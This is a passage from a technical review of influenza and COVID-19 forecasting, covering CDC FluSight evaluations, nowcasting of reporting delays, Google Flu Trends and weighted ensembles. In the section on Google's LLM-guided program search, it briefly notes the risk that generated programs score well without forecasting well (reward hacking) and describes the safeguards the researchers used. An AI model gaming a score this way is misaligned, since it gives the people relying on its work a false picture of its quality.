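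Teams that had taken part for more years tended to forecast more accurately, and the correlation was statistically significant in four seasons. Hines and colleagues take this as a sign that sustained participation helps. Teams may well learn from their errors, but teams with poor results may also be more likely to quit, which would produce the same correlation even if no team improved. Tracking the same teams from year to year would help separate the two explanations.

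It is hard to say whether influenza forecasts as a whole have improved since 2014, because the score changed along with the target. For influenza-like illness, the researchers used the exponentiated logarithmic score:

$$\text{skill} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that a team gave to what happened, so higher is better. Evaluations of hospital admission forecasts used relative WIS on logarithmic counts. A skill of 0.4 in 2018 therefore can't be compared directly with a relative WIS of 0.8 in 2024.

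### The winter of 2025–26

The CDC collected forecasts of hospital admissions from 22 November 2025 to 20 May 2026 for the nation, the 50 states and Washington, D.C. According to CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026), 34 teams contributed 53 models, 39 of which had enough forecasts to score. Twelve of the 39 consistently beat the persistence baseline in every jurisdiction, including the FluSight ensemble, which ranked seventh overall.

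Admissions began to rise in mid-November and peaked at more than 40,000 in the week ending 27 December. Although the CDC classed the season as moderate, the ensemble's 50% and 95% intervals missed both the rise in late December and the fall in mid-January.

CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) gave an ensemble forecast with a likely range of 5,400 to 26,800 flu admissions for the week ending 27 December. The actual count was about 50% above the top of that range. Incomplete data may have contributed by giving the teams starting counts that were too low. In 29 states, fewer than 80% of hospitals had reported for the latest week.

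By mid-January the ensemble's range had become very wide. The CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of January 14, 2026* (2026) predicted a stable or uncertain trend, with 7,800 to 43,400 admissions in the week ending 31 January. That range ran from a steep decline to a return to about the December peak, so it was of little use for planning hospital staffing. The CDC also advised readers to treat the forecasts with more caution because they had performed worse during the recent rise.

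CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* found that the overall peak fell within the range expected in the agency's longer-range outlook, published in August 2025, but individual diseases did not behave as experts had expected. Errors for separate diseases can cancel out in a total, so a good forecast of overall demand for beds may still be wrong about influenza.

CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) reports that 43 groups contributed 53 forecasts to the challenge's ensemble in early December 2026, up from 30 groups and 38 forecasts a year earlier. ABC News' *Flu hospitalization rate at highest level for this time of year* (2026) reports that the influenza hospitalisation rate that October was the highest for that time of year since the 2010 season, though still fairly low.

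The CDC also launched a new forecasting website that month. According to WSB-TV's *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever* (2026), the agency claims that the site's tool identifies peaks two to three weeks earlier than previous approaches did in states, and up to a week and a half earlier in communities. This could mean predicting a peak or recognising it sooner after it has passed, and only a prediction would have helped hospitals prepare in December 2025.

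### Google's ensemble of AI-written models

Shamsi (2026) reports in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* that Google's model came first in the CDC's 2025–26 evaluation. The model, named Google_SAI-FluEns in FluSight, is an ensemble of forecasting programs that an AI system wrote.

Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, describe a system that uses a large language model to write forecasting programs. The system runs each program and scores its forecasts, and the scores guide the language model as it writes new versions. One program can lead to several others, so the attempts branch like a tree. The system produced a varied set of models for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), and the researchers combined them into an ensemble for each disease.

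Such a search can find programs that score well without forecasting well (reward hacking). Martinson and colleagues report that optimising errors on a logarithmic scale prevented this. They also used an automated judge to check that each program followed the epidemiological theory it was supposed to implement.

Another risk of trying many programs on the same past data is that some will fit by luck, like the best of Mahmud's thousand ARIMA settings. The search doesn't always succeed even on past data. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), which introduced the system, reports that nine of the generated models did worse than the persistence baseline in retrospective COVID-19 tests.

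The real-time results are therefore much stronger evidence. During the 2025–26 season, the system's ensembles consistently matched or beat the CDC hubs' ensembles for all three diseases, including RSV, for which there was little past data. This suggests that automated model building can now do much of the work of adapting a model to a new disease without a team of specialists.

*Four ways Google Research scientists have been using Empirical Research Assistance* (Google Research, 2026) had already reported in April that the company was at or near the top of public leaderboards for influenza and COVID-19. Nicholas Reich, who runs those leaderboards, consults on the project and co-authored the paper by Martinson and colleagues, so the CDC's evaluation is a useful separate check.

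First place over a whole season doesn't establish that the model forecast the December rise or the January fall well. The leaderboards score forecasts on a logarithmic scale, which gives a quiet week in April about as much weight as the peak week. Suppose two models forecast 26 weeks, of which 20 are quiet and six are turbulent:

| | Average score in quiet weeks | Average score in turbulent weeks | Season average |
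|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Model B | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.21 |

Lower scores are better, so Model A ranks first for the season even though its score is 25% worse in the turbulent weeks. Google's ensemble may have led in both kinds of weeks, but we would need separate scores for each phase to confirm that. We also can't tell from one winter whether the lead will last, since the performance of MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH has changed from season to season.

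### Influpaint's three seasons in real time

A model can rank first even when its prediction intervals are unreliable. In 2024–25, Influpaint, the diffusion model that fills in the rest of a season like the missing part of an image, ranked first of 36 models on both average WIS and mean absolute error, but only 53% of outcomes fell inside its 90% intervals.

Lemaitre and Lessler describe its performance as improving markedly over three seasons. The relative WIS shows a slight decline followed by a large improvement, while the coverage of its 50% intervals fell every year. The figures for 2022–23 come from Mathis and colleagues:

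| Season | Relative WIS | Outcomes inside the 50% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 1.05 | 40% |
| 2023–24 | 1.10 | 29% |
| 2024–25 | 0.71 | 15% |

Influpaint's central forecasts were much better in 2024–25, but its intervals were far too narrow. A model can have a low WIS despite such poor coverage if the counts fall just outside its intervals. Wider intervals would probably have improved the score further.

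Influpaint ranked only 11th that season on relative WIS. The two WIS rankings would normally be identical if every team had submitted every forecast, so missing forecasts probably explain the difference. The relative ranking is fairer because it accounts for them.

The team changed Influpaint's training data and how it filled in missing weeks between seasons, so the improvement can't be attributed to an extra year of influenza data. When the researchers reran the 2024–25 season with corrected counts, the 90% intervals contained 85% of outcomes instead of 53%. Influpaint has no nowcasting step and treats the latest counts as final, so later revisions may explain part of its overconfidence in real time. Changes to the model could also have contributed to the better coverage in the rerun.

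The FluSight ensemble did worse in the same rerun than in the ten-season comparison. On total WIS, it ranked eighth of 33 in 2023–24 and 20th of 43 in 2024–25. Hines and colleagues scored logarithmic counts, which give small states more weight, whereas large states and high peaks dominate total WIS. The ensemble can therefore be a safe choice across most of the country and still do poorly where there are the most patients.

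### Germany in 2024–25

*Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle et al., 2026) evaluates Germany's forecast hub for winter infections. Eight models covered the hub's two main targets, which were visits to general practitioners for acute respiratory infections and hospital admissions for severe ones. The hub also forecast confirmed influenza and RSV cases, with one model for each.

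All these counts changed after their first publication, so the teams combined their forecasts with nowcasts. The nowcasts were good overall, but some were too high in early January because of the Christmas break.

For example, suppose 80% of cases are normally reported in the first week, but only 50% are over Christmas. A model fitted to the holiday delay will double the first count in January. If reporting is back to normal by then and the true number is 1,000, the first count is 800 and the nowcast is 1,600. A forecast that starts from this nowcast begins 60% too high.

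The forecasts were well calibrated overall, and most models beat simple benchmarks. When the evaluation included separate forecasts for each age group, most of the differences from the persistence benchmark were statistically significant. The ensemble was among the best forecasts but didn't consistently beat the individual models, unlike in earlier German projects.

The peak was again the hard part to forecast. Many models predicted curves that were too flat and peaked too early. For severe infections, they predicted that admissions would fall from late January, but the decline didn't begin until mid-February.

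### Why forecasts of a peak come out too flat

Uncertainty about timing can flatten a forecast even if every possible epidemic has a sharp peak. Suppose a model considers three equally likely outcomes, each with a peak of 100 admissions:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early peak | 100 | 70 | 40 |
| Middle peak | 70 | 100 | 70 |
| Late peak | 40 | 70 | 100 |
| Median for each week | 70 | 70 | 70 |

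The median is flat at 70, although all three outcomes reach 100. Each weekly median is a reasonable forecast for that week, but together they badly underestimate the peak. The same thing happens when an ensemble takes the median of several models that disagree about when the peak will come. Mathis and colleagues also link uncertainty about peak timing to ensembles that predict too little during steep rises and too much during steep falls.

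Forecasters can avoid this by keeping the whole curves. In the example, every curve peaks at 100, so the forecast peak is 100 even though its date is uncertain. Influpaint produces complete curves, so users can read the height and date of each peak from them. FluSight's weekly ranges don't contain this information.

Flattening doesn't explain all the errors, because good 95% intervals should still include the higher outcomes, and the US intervals in December 2025 did not. It also doesn't explain why so many German forecasts predicted the peak too early. The models may have learned a typical peak date from past winters, which would make forecasts more accurate in an average season but less accurate in a late one.

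### Shared errors in Germany and the United States

In both Germany and the United States, many models beat a persistence baseline over a season, but forecasts were poor around the peak. German models predicted the decline too early, while the US ensemble in January 2026 still did not clearly predict a decline more than two weeks after the peak. Neither country's ensemble outperformed individual models as clearly as the COVID-19 ensembles had.

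The German forecasts were better calibrated than those of the FluSight ensemble, whose 90% intervals contained only 76% of outcomes in the same winter, 2024–25. The German nowcasts may have helped, but the main German targets also combine several diseases. If influenza, RSV and COVID-19 peak at different times, their total changes more gradually than influenza alone and is easier to forecast.

The similar errors around the peak suggest that the problem doesn't come from one country's reporting system. But they provide little evidence about whether a model fitted in one country would work in another, since neither project tested this.

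## Changes in testing and reporting

A forecast can fail even when the virus spreads exactly as expected, because the way authorities count cases has changed. Suppose infections rise from 10,000 to 15,000 in a week while ascertainment falls from 40% to 20%, perhaps because laboratories have run out of capacity. Reported cases then fall from 4,000 to 3,000. The same counts would appear if ascertainment stayed at 40% and infections fell to 7,500:

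| | Week 1 | Week 2, ascertainment halves | Week 2, real decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections | 10,000 | 15,000 | 7,500 |
| Ascertainment | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Reported cases | 4,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Hospital admissions (2% of infections) | 200 | 300 | 150 |

The growth equation given earlier shows why the case counts can't be used to tell which explanation is right. Under both, the logarithm of reported cases changes by −0.288. If ascertainment halves, infections contribute +0.405 and ascertainment contributes −0.693. In a real decline, infections contribute the whole −0.288. Any other pair of contributions with the same sum fits the counts equally well.

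The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If infections grow by another 50% and ascertainment stays at 20%, there will be 4,500 reported cases in the third week. A model that continues the 25% fall would forecast 2,250, half that number.

Forecast scores may not reveal the problem, because evaluators compare forecasts with reported counts. A forecast of 3,000 cases for the second week would have scored perfectly, but anyone who took it to mean that infections were falling would have been wrong.

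### Other data that can help

Hospital admissions distinguish the two situations in the table because they don't depend on how many people with mild symptoms get tested. But admissions lag reported cases, and the share of infections that leads to admission changes with new variants and vaccination.

Test positivity, the share of tests that come back positive, is available sooner. If laboratories ran 40,000 tests in the first week and 15,000 in the second, positivity doubled from 10% to 20%, which suggests that testing missed more infections in the second week. But positivity overstates the growth, since infections rose by only half. It can even rise while infections fall if clinics start to reserve tests for the sickest patients.

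Wastewater contains virus from people who never get tested. Each infected person sheds virus for days, so virus levels in wastewater follow the number of people currently shedding more closely than the number of new infections. Surveys that test a random sample of the population don't depend on who seeks a test, but they are expensive and need large samples when infections are rare.

Hospital admissions, wastewater levels and test positivity are each insufficient alone, but if all three rise while reported cases fall, it is more likely that the share of infections being reported has dropped than that infections have.

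The extra data must also arrive in time. Mellor, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance* that an indicator that runs two weeks ahead of admissions but takes a week to process gives only one week of warning. They also recommend checking the relation between the indicator and admissions separately in several periods, because an average over the whole record can hide periods when the indicator stopped working.

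### Revisions and nowcasts

Recent counts have a further problem, which is that many reports have yet to arrive. Suppose 100 people test positive on Monday, 120 on Tuesday and 150 on Wednesday. The health authority receives half of the results on the same day, 80% by the next day and all of them by the day after that. The table shows what it publishes:

| Date of test | Published Monday | Published Tuesday | Published Wednesday | Published Thursday | Published Friday |
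|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 50 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Tuesday | – | 60 | 96 | 120 | 120 |
| Wednesday | – | – | 75 | 120 | 150 |

Wednesday's column shows 100, 96 and 75, which looks like a decline although cases are rising quickly. These figures are Wednesday's vintage data, meaning the data as they stood that day. Researchers can recover them later only if someone has saved every version. The database described in *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* saves these versions for many US series.

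A simple nowcast divides each incomplete count by the share of reports that normally arrives by then. If $y_d$ is the count so far for a day that lies $d$ days back, and $F_d$ is the usual share, then

$$\hat{y} = \frac{y_d}{F_d}$$

On Wednesday this gives $75/0.5 = 150$ and $96/0.8 = 120$, both correct. If laboratories are so busy that only 40% of Wednesday's results arrive on the same day, the first count is 60 and the nowcast is 120 instead of 150. The error depends on the ratio of the actual share to the assumed one, here 0.4/0.5, so the nowcast is 20% too low. Delays often lengthen when cases surge, so nowcasts with this error tend to understate growth. In Germany after Christmas 2024, by contrast, some of the nowcasts that Schienle evaluated were too high.

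A nowcast corrects only for late reports. In the first example, the missing infections are never recorded, so scaling up the counts for delays wouldn't reveal the rise.

Percentages can rise or fall as more reports come in. According to *Forecasting dengue and influenza incidences using a sparse representation of Google trends*, the first US figures for influenza-like illness can change by up to 25% either way, and revisions can continue for 40 weeks. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* reports that the first figures are generally too low early in the season and too high towards its end. Forecasts that use these figures without correction may therefore predict a peak that is too low and too late, and later in the season, an epidemic that lasts too long.

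### Nowcasts of German hospital admissions

In November 2021, Germany began tying COVID-19 restrictions to the number of hospitalised cases per 100,000 people over seven days. The official figure counted patients by the date their positive test was registered, not the date they were admitted. Someone who tested positive on 1 December and entered hospital on 12 December was added to the count for 1 December. Any correction for delays therefore had to account for both the time until the person became seriously ill and the time the hospital took to report the admission.

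*Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* (Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) compared eight nowcasting models in real time from 22 November 2021 to 29 April 2022. The researchers registered their evaluation plan at the start. Every day, each model estimated the final figures for that day and the previous 28, and the researchers later scored the estimates against the data as of 8 August 2022.

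The first published figure included only 50% to 60% of the eventual hospitalisations. After 14 days it included about 85%, and even after 70 days more than 3% were still missing. The first figure was over 75% complete in Bremen but less than 50% complete in Saxony. The government applied its thresholds of 3, 6 and 9 to the first figure, but a first figure of 3 meant a final value below 4 in Bremen and above 6 in Saxony.

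Most of the models cut the error of the uncorrected figures by roughly 80%, and the best, from the Technical University of Ilmenau, cut it by about 90%. For the most recent days, an average of all the models did best.

The uncertainty ranges were much less reliable. Nearly all the models had 50% and 95% intervals that contained too few of the final values. Coverage was worse for older dates, even though most of their data had already arrived. Most teams assumed that no report would take longer than about 40 days, so their nowcasts were slightly too low. The intervals for the current day were wide enough to include the final value anyway, but those for dates four weeks back were so narrow that some models' intervals contained only a few of the final values.

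The two best-calibrated models based their intervals on the errors of their own past nowcasts. One of them, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, also scored better when the researchers reran it with a maximum delay of 80 days, but they made this change after seeing the results. Part of the original error came from the choice of target, and the models did better when scored only on reports that arrived within 40 days.

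The largest failures came when reporting changed suddenly:

| When and where | What changed | Effect on the nowcast |
|---|---|---|
| Saxony, November 2021 | Overwhelmed hospitals reported late | Too low |
| Bremen, January 2022 | The authorities removed hospitalisations from the record, probably because of earlier reporting errors | Too high |
| Germany, after Easter 2022 | Fewer early reports than usual over the holiday | Too low |

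Wolffram and colleagues warned about the problem in Saxony on their website, but most of the models still assumed normal delays. After Easter, the changing delays led one model to produce an extremely wide range for Lower Saxony, which distorted the mean of the models but not their median.

The Ilmenau model estimated late hospitalisations from the number of confirmed cases and assumed that the share of cases ending up in hospital would stay the same. When the milder Omicron variant replaced Delta in January 2022, that share fell and the model's nowcasts were too high. The other models didn't use case counts and did not show this overestimate.

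### How long a nowcast takes to learn new delays

Nowcasting models can relearn reporting delays from recent data, but only once those data are nearly complete. Tang, Rumack and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams*, tested a model that predicts how US figures will be revised. For COVID-19 insurance claims, they treated the count after 60 days as final, so the newest count the model could learn from was two months old. They retrained the model only every 30 days.

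The model worked well in most weeks. Two weeks after a given date, the published number of claims for that date was still off by about 20%, and the model reduced this error to about 13% or less. But its accuracy fell during the Omicron wave, when the revisions followed a pattern absent from the training data. Training on counts after a shorter wait would let the model adapt faster, but it would then learn to predict incomplete counts.

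### What finalised data hide

In *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021) measured how much retrospective studies overstate their models' accuracy by using finalised counts. They forecast COVID-19 case rates 7 to 21 days ahead in 306 US hospital regions, on every day from 9 June to 31 December 2020. They first used only the data available on each date, then repeated the experiment with finalised data.

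The finalised data made the models look up to 10% better. This difference is large because even the best models beat persistence by only about 20% on vintage data, and by about 10% at the longest horizons. The ranking also changed. Two measures of doctor visits for COVID-like symptoms, from different sets of insurance claims, did about equally well on finalised data, but one was clearly better on vintage data because its early values needed less revision.

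The main purpose of the study was to find out whether such extra signals improve forecasts. The basic model predicted each quantile $\tau$ of the case rate $a$ days ahead from the current rate and the rates 7 and 14 days earlier. The researchers then added the same three values of one extra signal $x$:

$$Q_\tau(y_{t+a}) = \alpha + \sum_{j=0}^{2} \beta_j\, y_{t-7j} + \sum_{j=0}^{2} \gamma_j\, x_{t-7j}$$

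They refitted the model for every forecast date on the latest 21 days of data from all the regions. The two versions differ only in the last term, which adds the signal, so any change in accuracy comes from adding it. Replacing the signal with random noise gave essentially no improvement, so the benefit came from the information in the signal.

They tested five signals: three from insurance claims, one from a survey that asked Facebook users whether they knew of sick people nearby, and one from Google searches about loss of smell or taste. Most improved the forecasts modestly on average, but mainly when cases were flat or falling. When cases had risen by at least 25% in a week, the claims signals often made the forecasts worse, and only the Google signal helped on average.

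The Google result is also the furthest from a real-time test. Google didn't publish the data until September 2020 and then released them at least a week late, but McDonald and colleagues used them as if they had been available immediately. They argue that the delay was avoidable and that there was no reason for the values to be revised later. Even so, a forecaster in summer 2020 couldn't have used this signal, and one in the autumn would have had data at least a week old.

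*Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator* used finalised data to test how much case counts could improve forecasts of US hospital admissions under ideal conditions. According to Mellor and colleagues' summary, adding case counts didn't consistently help. Real-time data would be unlikely to do better, because the latest days would be missing and others would still need revision.

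### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is the best-known case of a proxy that stopped tracking the illness it was meant to measure. From 2008 to 2015, Google used search queries to estimate the share of US doctor visits for influenza-like illness, one to two weeks before the CDC published its own figure. Google's engineers had chosen the 45 queries, out of 50 million common ones, that best fitted the CDC's data from 2003 to 2007.

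Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, compared the estimates with official data from the fitting period and from later use. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the week-to-week variation in the official figures that the estimates explain:

| Area | Original model, fitting period | Original model, later use | Updated model, fitting period | Updated model, later use |
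|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Mid-Atlantic states | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| New York City | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

The original Google Flu Trends model missed the first wave of the 2009 influenza pandemic. That spring, the CDC's data showed more than 30 times as many visits above the normal seasonal level as Google's estimates did. The wave came outside the usual season, so people may have searched differently than in winter. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) describes the updated model of September 2009, which used data from the start of the pandemic.

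The updated model instead overestimated the 2012–13 peak, putting it at 10.6% of doctor visits when the CDC's figure was 6.1%. According to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, it also placed the peak three weeks late. The estimates still rose and fell roughly with the CDC's figures, so the correlation for that season was high ($R^2$ = 0.90) despite the very large error in level.

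Researchers disagree about why Google Flu Trends overestimated influenza. A common explanation was that alarming news coverage led healthy people to search for influenza. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Parable of Google Flu* that news coverage can't explain errors that lasted for two years, with estimates too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. They blame changes to Google's search engine. Google announced in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms. Both changes could have increased searches about influenza without any increase in illness.

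The timing fits, but the evidence is indirect, because Google never published the 45 queries and nobody outside the company could rerun the model. Lazer and colleagues also suspect that the original model was fitted too closely to its data. With 50 million queries and only 1,152 data points, some queries would match the influenza season by chance or because they were popular in winter. Olson and colleagues add that the later epidemics differed from the earlier ones in timing, location and the ages of those affected. Several of these causes may have acted together.

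Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, defend the approach. They argue that critics should have compared it with the CDC's first, incomplete figures because officials had only these at the time. Even by that standard, Google Flu Trends had a mean squared error 2.5 times that of the CDC's first figures when they left out the 2012–13 season, and about 33 times in that season.

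But the errors in Google's estimates were regular enough to correct. A random forest that combined the estimates with recent CDC data cut the squared error by 44% in four ordinary seasons and by 89% in 2012–13. The CDC's own first figures were still more accurate than the corrected estimates in every season except 2011–12, when the corrected estimates were slightly better, although Kandula and Shaman write that the corrected estimates were more accurate. The corrected estimates were available a week earlier, however, and in ordinary seasons they were more accurate than an ARIMA forecast for the same week. Using them also improved ARIMA's forecasts for later weeks, reducing its squared error by 20% overall.

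### Home tests, weekly reports and missing hospitals

As people switch to home tests, the share of infections that are reported falls gradually, because most people don't report the results. If infections grow by 5% a week while this share falls by 5% of its previous value each week, reported cases stay almost flat, since $1.05 \times 0.95 \approx 1$. The switch distorts the growth rate of reported cases for as long as it continues, whereas a sudden drop in testing distorts it only briefly.

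Forecasts of reported cases may remain accurate during such a shift, because a model fitted to recent data will treat a fall in the share of infections reported as part of the trend. Forecasts of deaths or admissions based on case counts are more vulnerable to error, since each reported case now represents more infections. The US hub's evaluations can't be used to measure either effect, because new variants and vaccination changed the same relationships at the same time.

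Weekly reporting leaves forecasters with older data. Massachusetts switched from daily to weekly updates, published on Thursdays, after 8 July 2022, so a forecaster working on a Wednesday had data released six days earlier. Weekly totals also hide a turning point in the middle of the week. But they remove the weekday pattern and are more complete when published. Tang and colleagues found that the state received over 90% of its confirmed cases within seven days, and they ended their test at the switch because weekly counts hardly needed their correction.

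Kandula and Shaman's experiment gives a rough idea of how much a week's delay worsens forecasts. Adding another week of data, estimated from searches, cut ARIMA's squared error by 25% for forecasts two weeks ahead and by 19% for those four weeks ahead. The effect could be quite different for COVID-19, because influenza follows a more regular seasonal pattern.

Hospital data changed more abruptly. US hospitals no longer had to report COVID-19 and influenza admissions to the federal government after 30 April 2024, and the requirement returned on 1 November. If half the hospitals in a state stop reporting, its count can halve while admissions stay the same. Missing hospital reports are easier to correct for than home testing, because the authorities know which hospitals are missing. They can count only the hospitals that reported in both of the weeks being compared, although this may mislead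 if the hospitals that stop reporting are small rural ones.

The gap fell mostly outside the influenza season but included the summer wave of COVID-19, so it probably harmed COVID-19 forecasts more than influenza forecasts. Comparing forecast scores from before and after the gap can't show how much harm it did, because the epidemics also differed. A better test would run the same model twice on a period with complete reports, once with all the data and once without the hospitals that later stopped reporting. Tang and colleagues excluded periods in which the volume of insurance claims or antigen tests dropped for months, so their results don't show how well their method works during a break of this kind.

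## Methods that adapt to change

Forecasters can make their methods respond sooner to changes in an epidemic. They can refit a model on recent data only, change models as a wave develops, give more weight to models that have done well lately, widen the prediction intervals after a miss, or ask people for their own forecasts. Most of these methods react to errors that have already happened, so their value depends on how long they take to react and how much accuracy they lose when nothing has changed.

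### Refitting on recent data

A forecaster who refits a model every week still has to decide how far back the training data should go. A short window contains little data, so chance has a large effect on the fit, while a long window still includes data from the previous phase of the epidemic after a new one has begun.

In the earlier example, weekly cases grow by a factor of 1.5 until the turn, and then each count is 0.8 times the one before. On the natural log scale, weekly growth drops from 0.405 to −0.223. Suppose a model uses the average growth in its window as its forecast, and noise typically shifts each week's growth by 0.2.

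| Window | Weeks of decline before the model forecasts a decline | Typical error in weekly growth when the trend holds | Four-week forecast if growth is too high by that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 3 | 0.10 | 49% too high |
| 16 weeks | 11 | 0.05 | 22% too high |

The longer window halves the error in the growth estimate while the trend holds, but the wave may be over by the time the estimate shows the decline.

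Online learning gradually reduces the weight of old data instead of cutting them off sharply. The forecaster moves the estimate a fraction of the way towards each new observation. Like the length of the window, this fraction determines how quickly the estimate adapts. An estimate that moves halfway each week becomes negative two weeks after the turn, while one that moves a tenth of the way takes ten weeks.

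Fitting a model to many places at once makes estimates from a short training window less noisy. McDonald and colleagues could train their case model on just 21 days of data because they pooled 306 hospital regions. But cases in neighbouring regions often start rising or falling at the same time, so the data contain fewer independent examples than there are regions.

In Jordan, the best short-term model in *Short-Term and Long-Term COVID-19 Pandemic Forecasting Revisited* used the latest 10 to 20 days of data and adapted fast enough to follow the Omicron wave. The long-term model could describe the same wave only after the researchers gave five of its parameters new values. Its equation was therefore flexible enough to fit Omicron, but this doesn't show that it could have forecast the wave.

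The US model in *Accurate long-range forecasting of COVID-19 mortality in the USA* adapts even more. The researchers fitted new parameters for every forecast date and horizon, searched for the most useful inputs, and chose between candidate models by their error on only the last part of the training data. They report an average error of 9% for forecasts up to ten weeks ahead, and 19% to 48% better accuracy than other published models. An overall average reveals little about accuracy at turning points, where choosing by recent error is riskiest. Just before a peak, the candidate with the smallest recent error will usually be one that predicts a continued rise.

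### Changing models during Belgium's first wave

Instead of refitting one model, a forecaster can use a different one in each phase. Nguyen, Braeye and colleagues (2021), in *Multivariate phenomenological models for real-time short-term forecasts of hospital capacity*, tried this on Belgian hospital admissions from March to June 2020. They began with exponential growth and then moved to a curve that levels off:

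$$\mu' = p\,\mu, \qquad \mu' = p\,\mu\left(1 - \frac{\mu}{k}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the expected number of admissions per day, $\mu'$ is its rate of change, $p$ is the early growth rate and $k$ is the plateau. Their third model was a symmetric bell-shaped curve, which comes from applying the logistic curve to cumulative admissions. The fourth was a Richards curve, which lets the decline be slower than the rise.

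The Richards curve can describe the whole wave, but before the peak, many different Richards curves fit the data about equally well and imply very different peaks. The simpler models avoid this problem because they don't require estimates of quantities that the early data can't determine.

The researchers allowed moves only from each model to the next. To decide when to move, they compared the WAIC of the current model and the next. WAIC is a measure of fit that penalises extra flexibility (lower is better). When the values were close, they kept both models and used the two forecasts as best and worst cases.

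On 16 March, with six days of data, the exponential model gave a doubling time of about two days, but the 95% range was one to four days. Its forecasts soon became too high, because Belgium had closed schools, cafés and restaurants after 13 March. By 20 March the levelling-off model fitted as well as the exponential model and forecast better, and by 24 March it also fitted better. The bell-shaped model replaced it on 10 April, just after the peak. The Richards curve then fitted the slow decline well. Unlike the earlier models, it forecast about as well ten days ahead as five days ahead.

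Switching therefore limited forecast errors after each change, but it didn't predict the changes. Estimates of the peak were unstable until the end of March, when admissions were already close to it. Later estimates were very good, but most of the wave had passed by then. The estimated total settled at about 17,245 admissions, close to the 17,388 that the hospitals had recorded by 1 June.

The analysis was retrospective and covered one wave in one country. Nguyen and colleagues compared their models only with one another, not with a persistence forecast. Because the method never returns to an earlier model, it would have kept predicting a decline when Belgium's second wave began. A forecaster could restart it with the exponential model, but would first have to recognise that a new wave had started.

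### Giving more weight to recently successful models

An ensemble can adapt by weighting its models according to their recent scores. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, tested this on forecasts from the US hub. Each week they took the ten models with the best relative WIS over the previous 12 weeks and gave model $m$ the weight

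$$w_m = \frac{e^{-\theta\, \text{rWIS}_m}}{\sum_j e^{-\theta\, \text{rWIS}_j}}$$

All models get equal weight when $\theta = 0$. If $\theta = 5$ and two models have relative WIS of 0.6 and 1.0, the better one gets 88% of the weight. The researchers re-estimated $\theta$ every week from past forecasts, using only data available at the time.

The trained ensembles beat the untrained ones for both cases and deaths between July 2020 and April 2021, while the researchers were developing the method. On 3 May 2021 they fixed the settings and began testing on new forecasts, continuing until March 2022. In this test, training still improved the forecasts of deaths but made those of cases worse. For cases in the states, the trained median's average WIS was about 2,400 higher than the untrained median's.

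The case results show that the best model one month may not be the best the next. Until June 2021 the trained ensemble relied heavily on LNQ-ens1, the leading case model. When that team stopped submitting, most of the weight moved to Karlen-pypm. In July, Karlen-pypm was the only model to predict rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best score. A few weeks later it had the worst score, because it predicted continued growth as the wave faded. The ensemble had raised its weight shortly before these bad forecasts. Much the same happened with JHUAPL-Bucky in the Omicron wave.

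Part of the problem is that nobody can score a four-week forecast until four weeks have passed, so the weights favor models that suited an earlier phase. Ray and colleagues also calculated in hindsight which weights would have been best each week, and these were only weakly related from one week to the next.

For deaths, unlike cases, a few models were consistently good, including Karlen-pypm and UMass-MechBayes. The best models for deaths also used reported cases, which let them anticipate some turning points, while many of the best models for cases just extended the trend. Training the ensemble therefore made it overshoot peaks more for cases and less for deaths. The hub adopted a trained ensemble for its official death forecasts in November 2021.

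For influenza, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, compared training windows of two, four and six weeks. The table shows how their national forecasts of hospital admissions scored relative to the untrained median, so a figure below 1 means that training helped:

| Season | Median, 2 weeks | Median, 4 weeks | Median, 6 weeks | Mean, 2 weeks |
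|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 1.10 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 2.32 |
| 2023–24 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 2024–25 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.08 | 0.80 |

The six-week median was the best of the six trained ensembles in 2023–24, but the next season it was the only one to do worse than the untrained median. Frutos and colleagues suggest that short windows suit seasons with rapid changes, such as 2024–25, which had several peaks. That fits the trade-off above, but three seasons are too few to confirm it. A forecaster in October also doesn't know whether the coming season will change rapidly. With six trained ensembles, one is likely to beat the untrained median in any season by luck.

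The trained ensembles needed six weeks of forecasts before the comparison could begin, so some had no forecasts from before the peak in 2022–23, when influenza came early.

The two-week mean's WIS fell from more than twice the untrained median's to 20% below it in two years. Sherratt and colleagues likewise found in Europe that the choice between mean and median mattered more than how they weighted the models.

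### Intervals that widen after a miss

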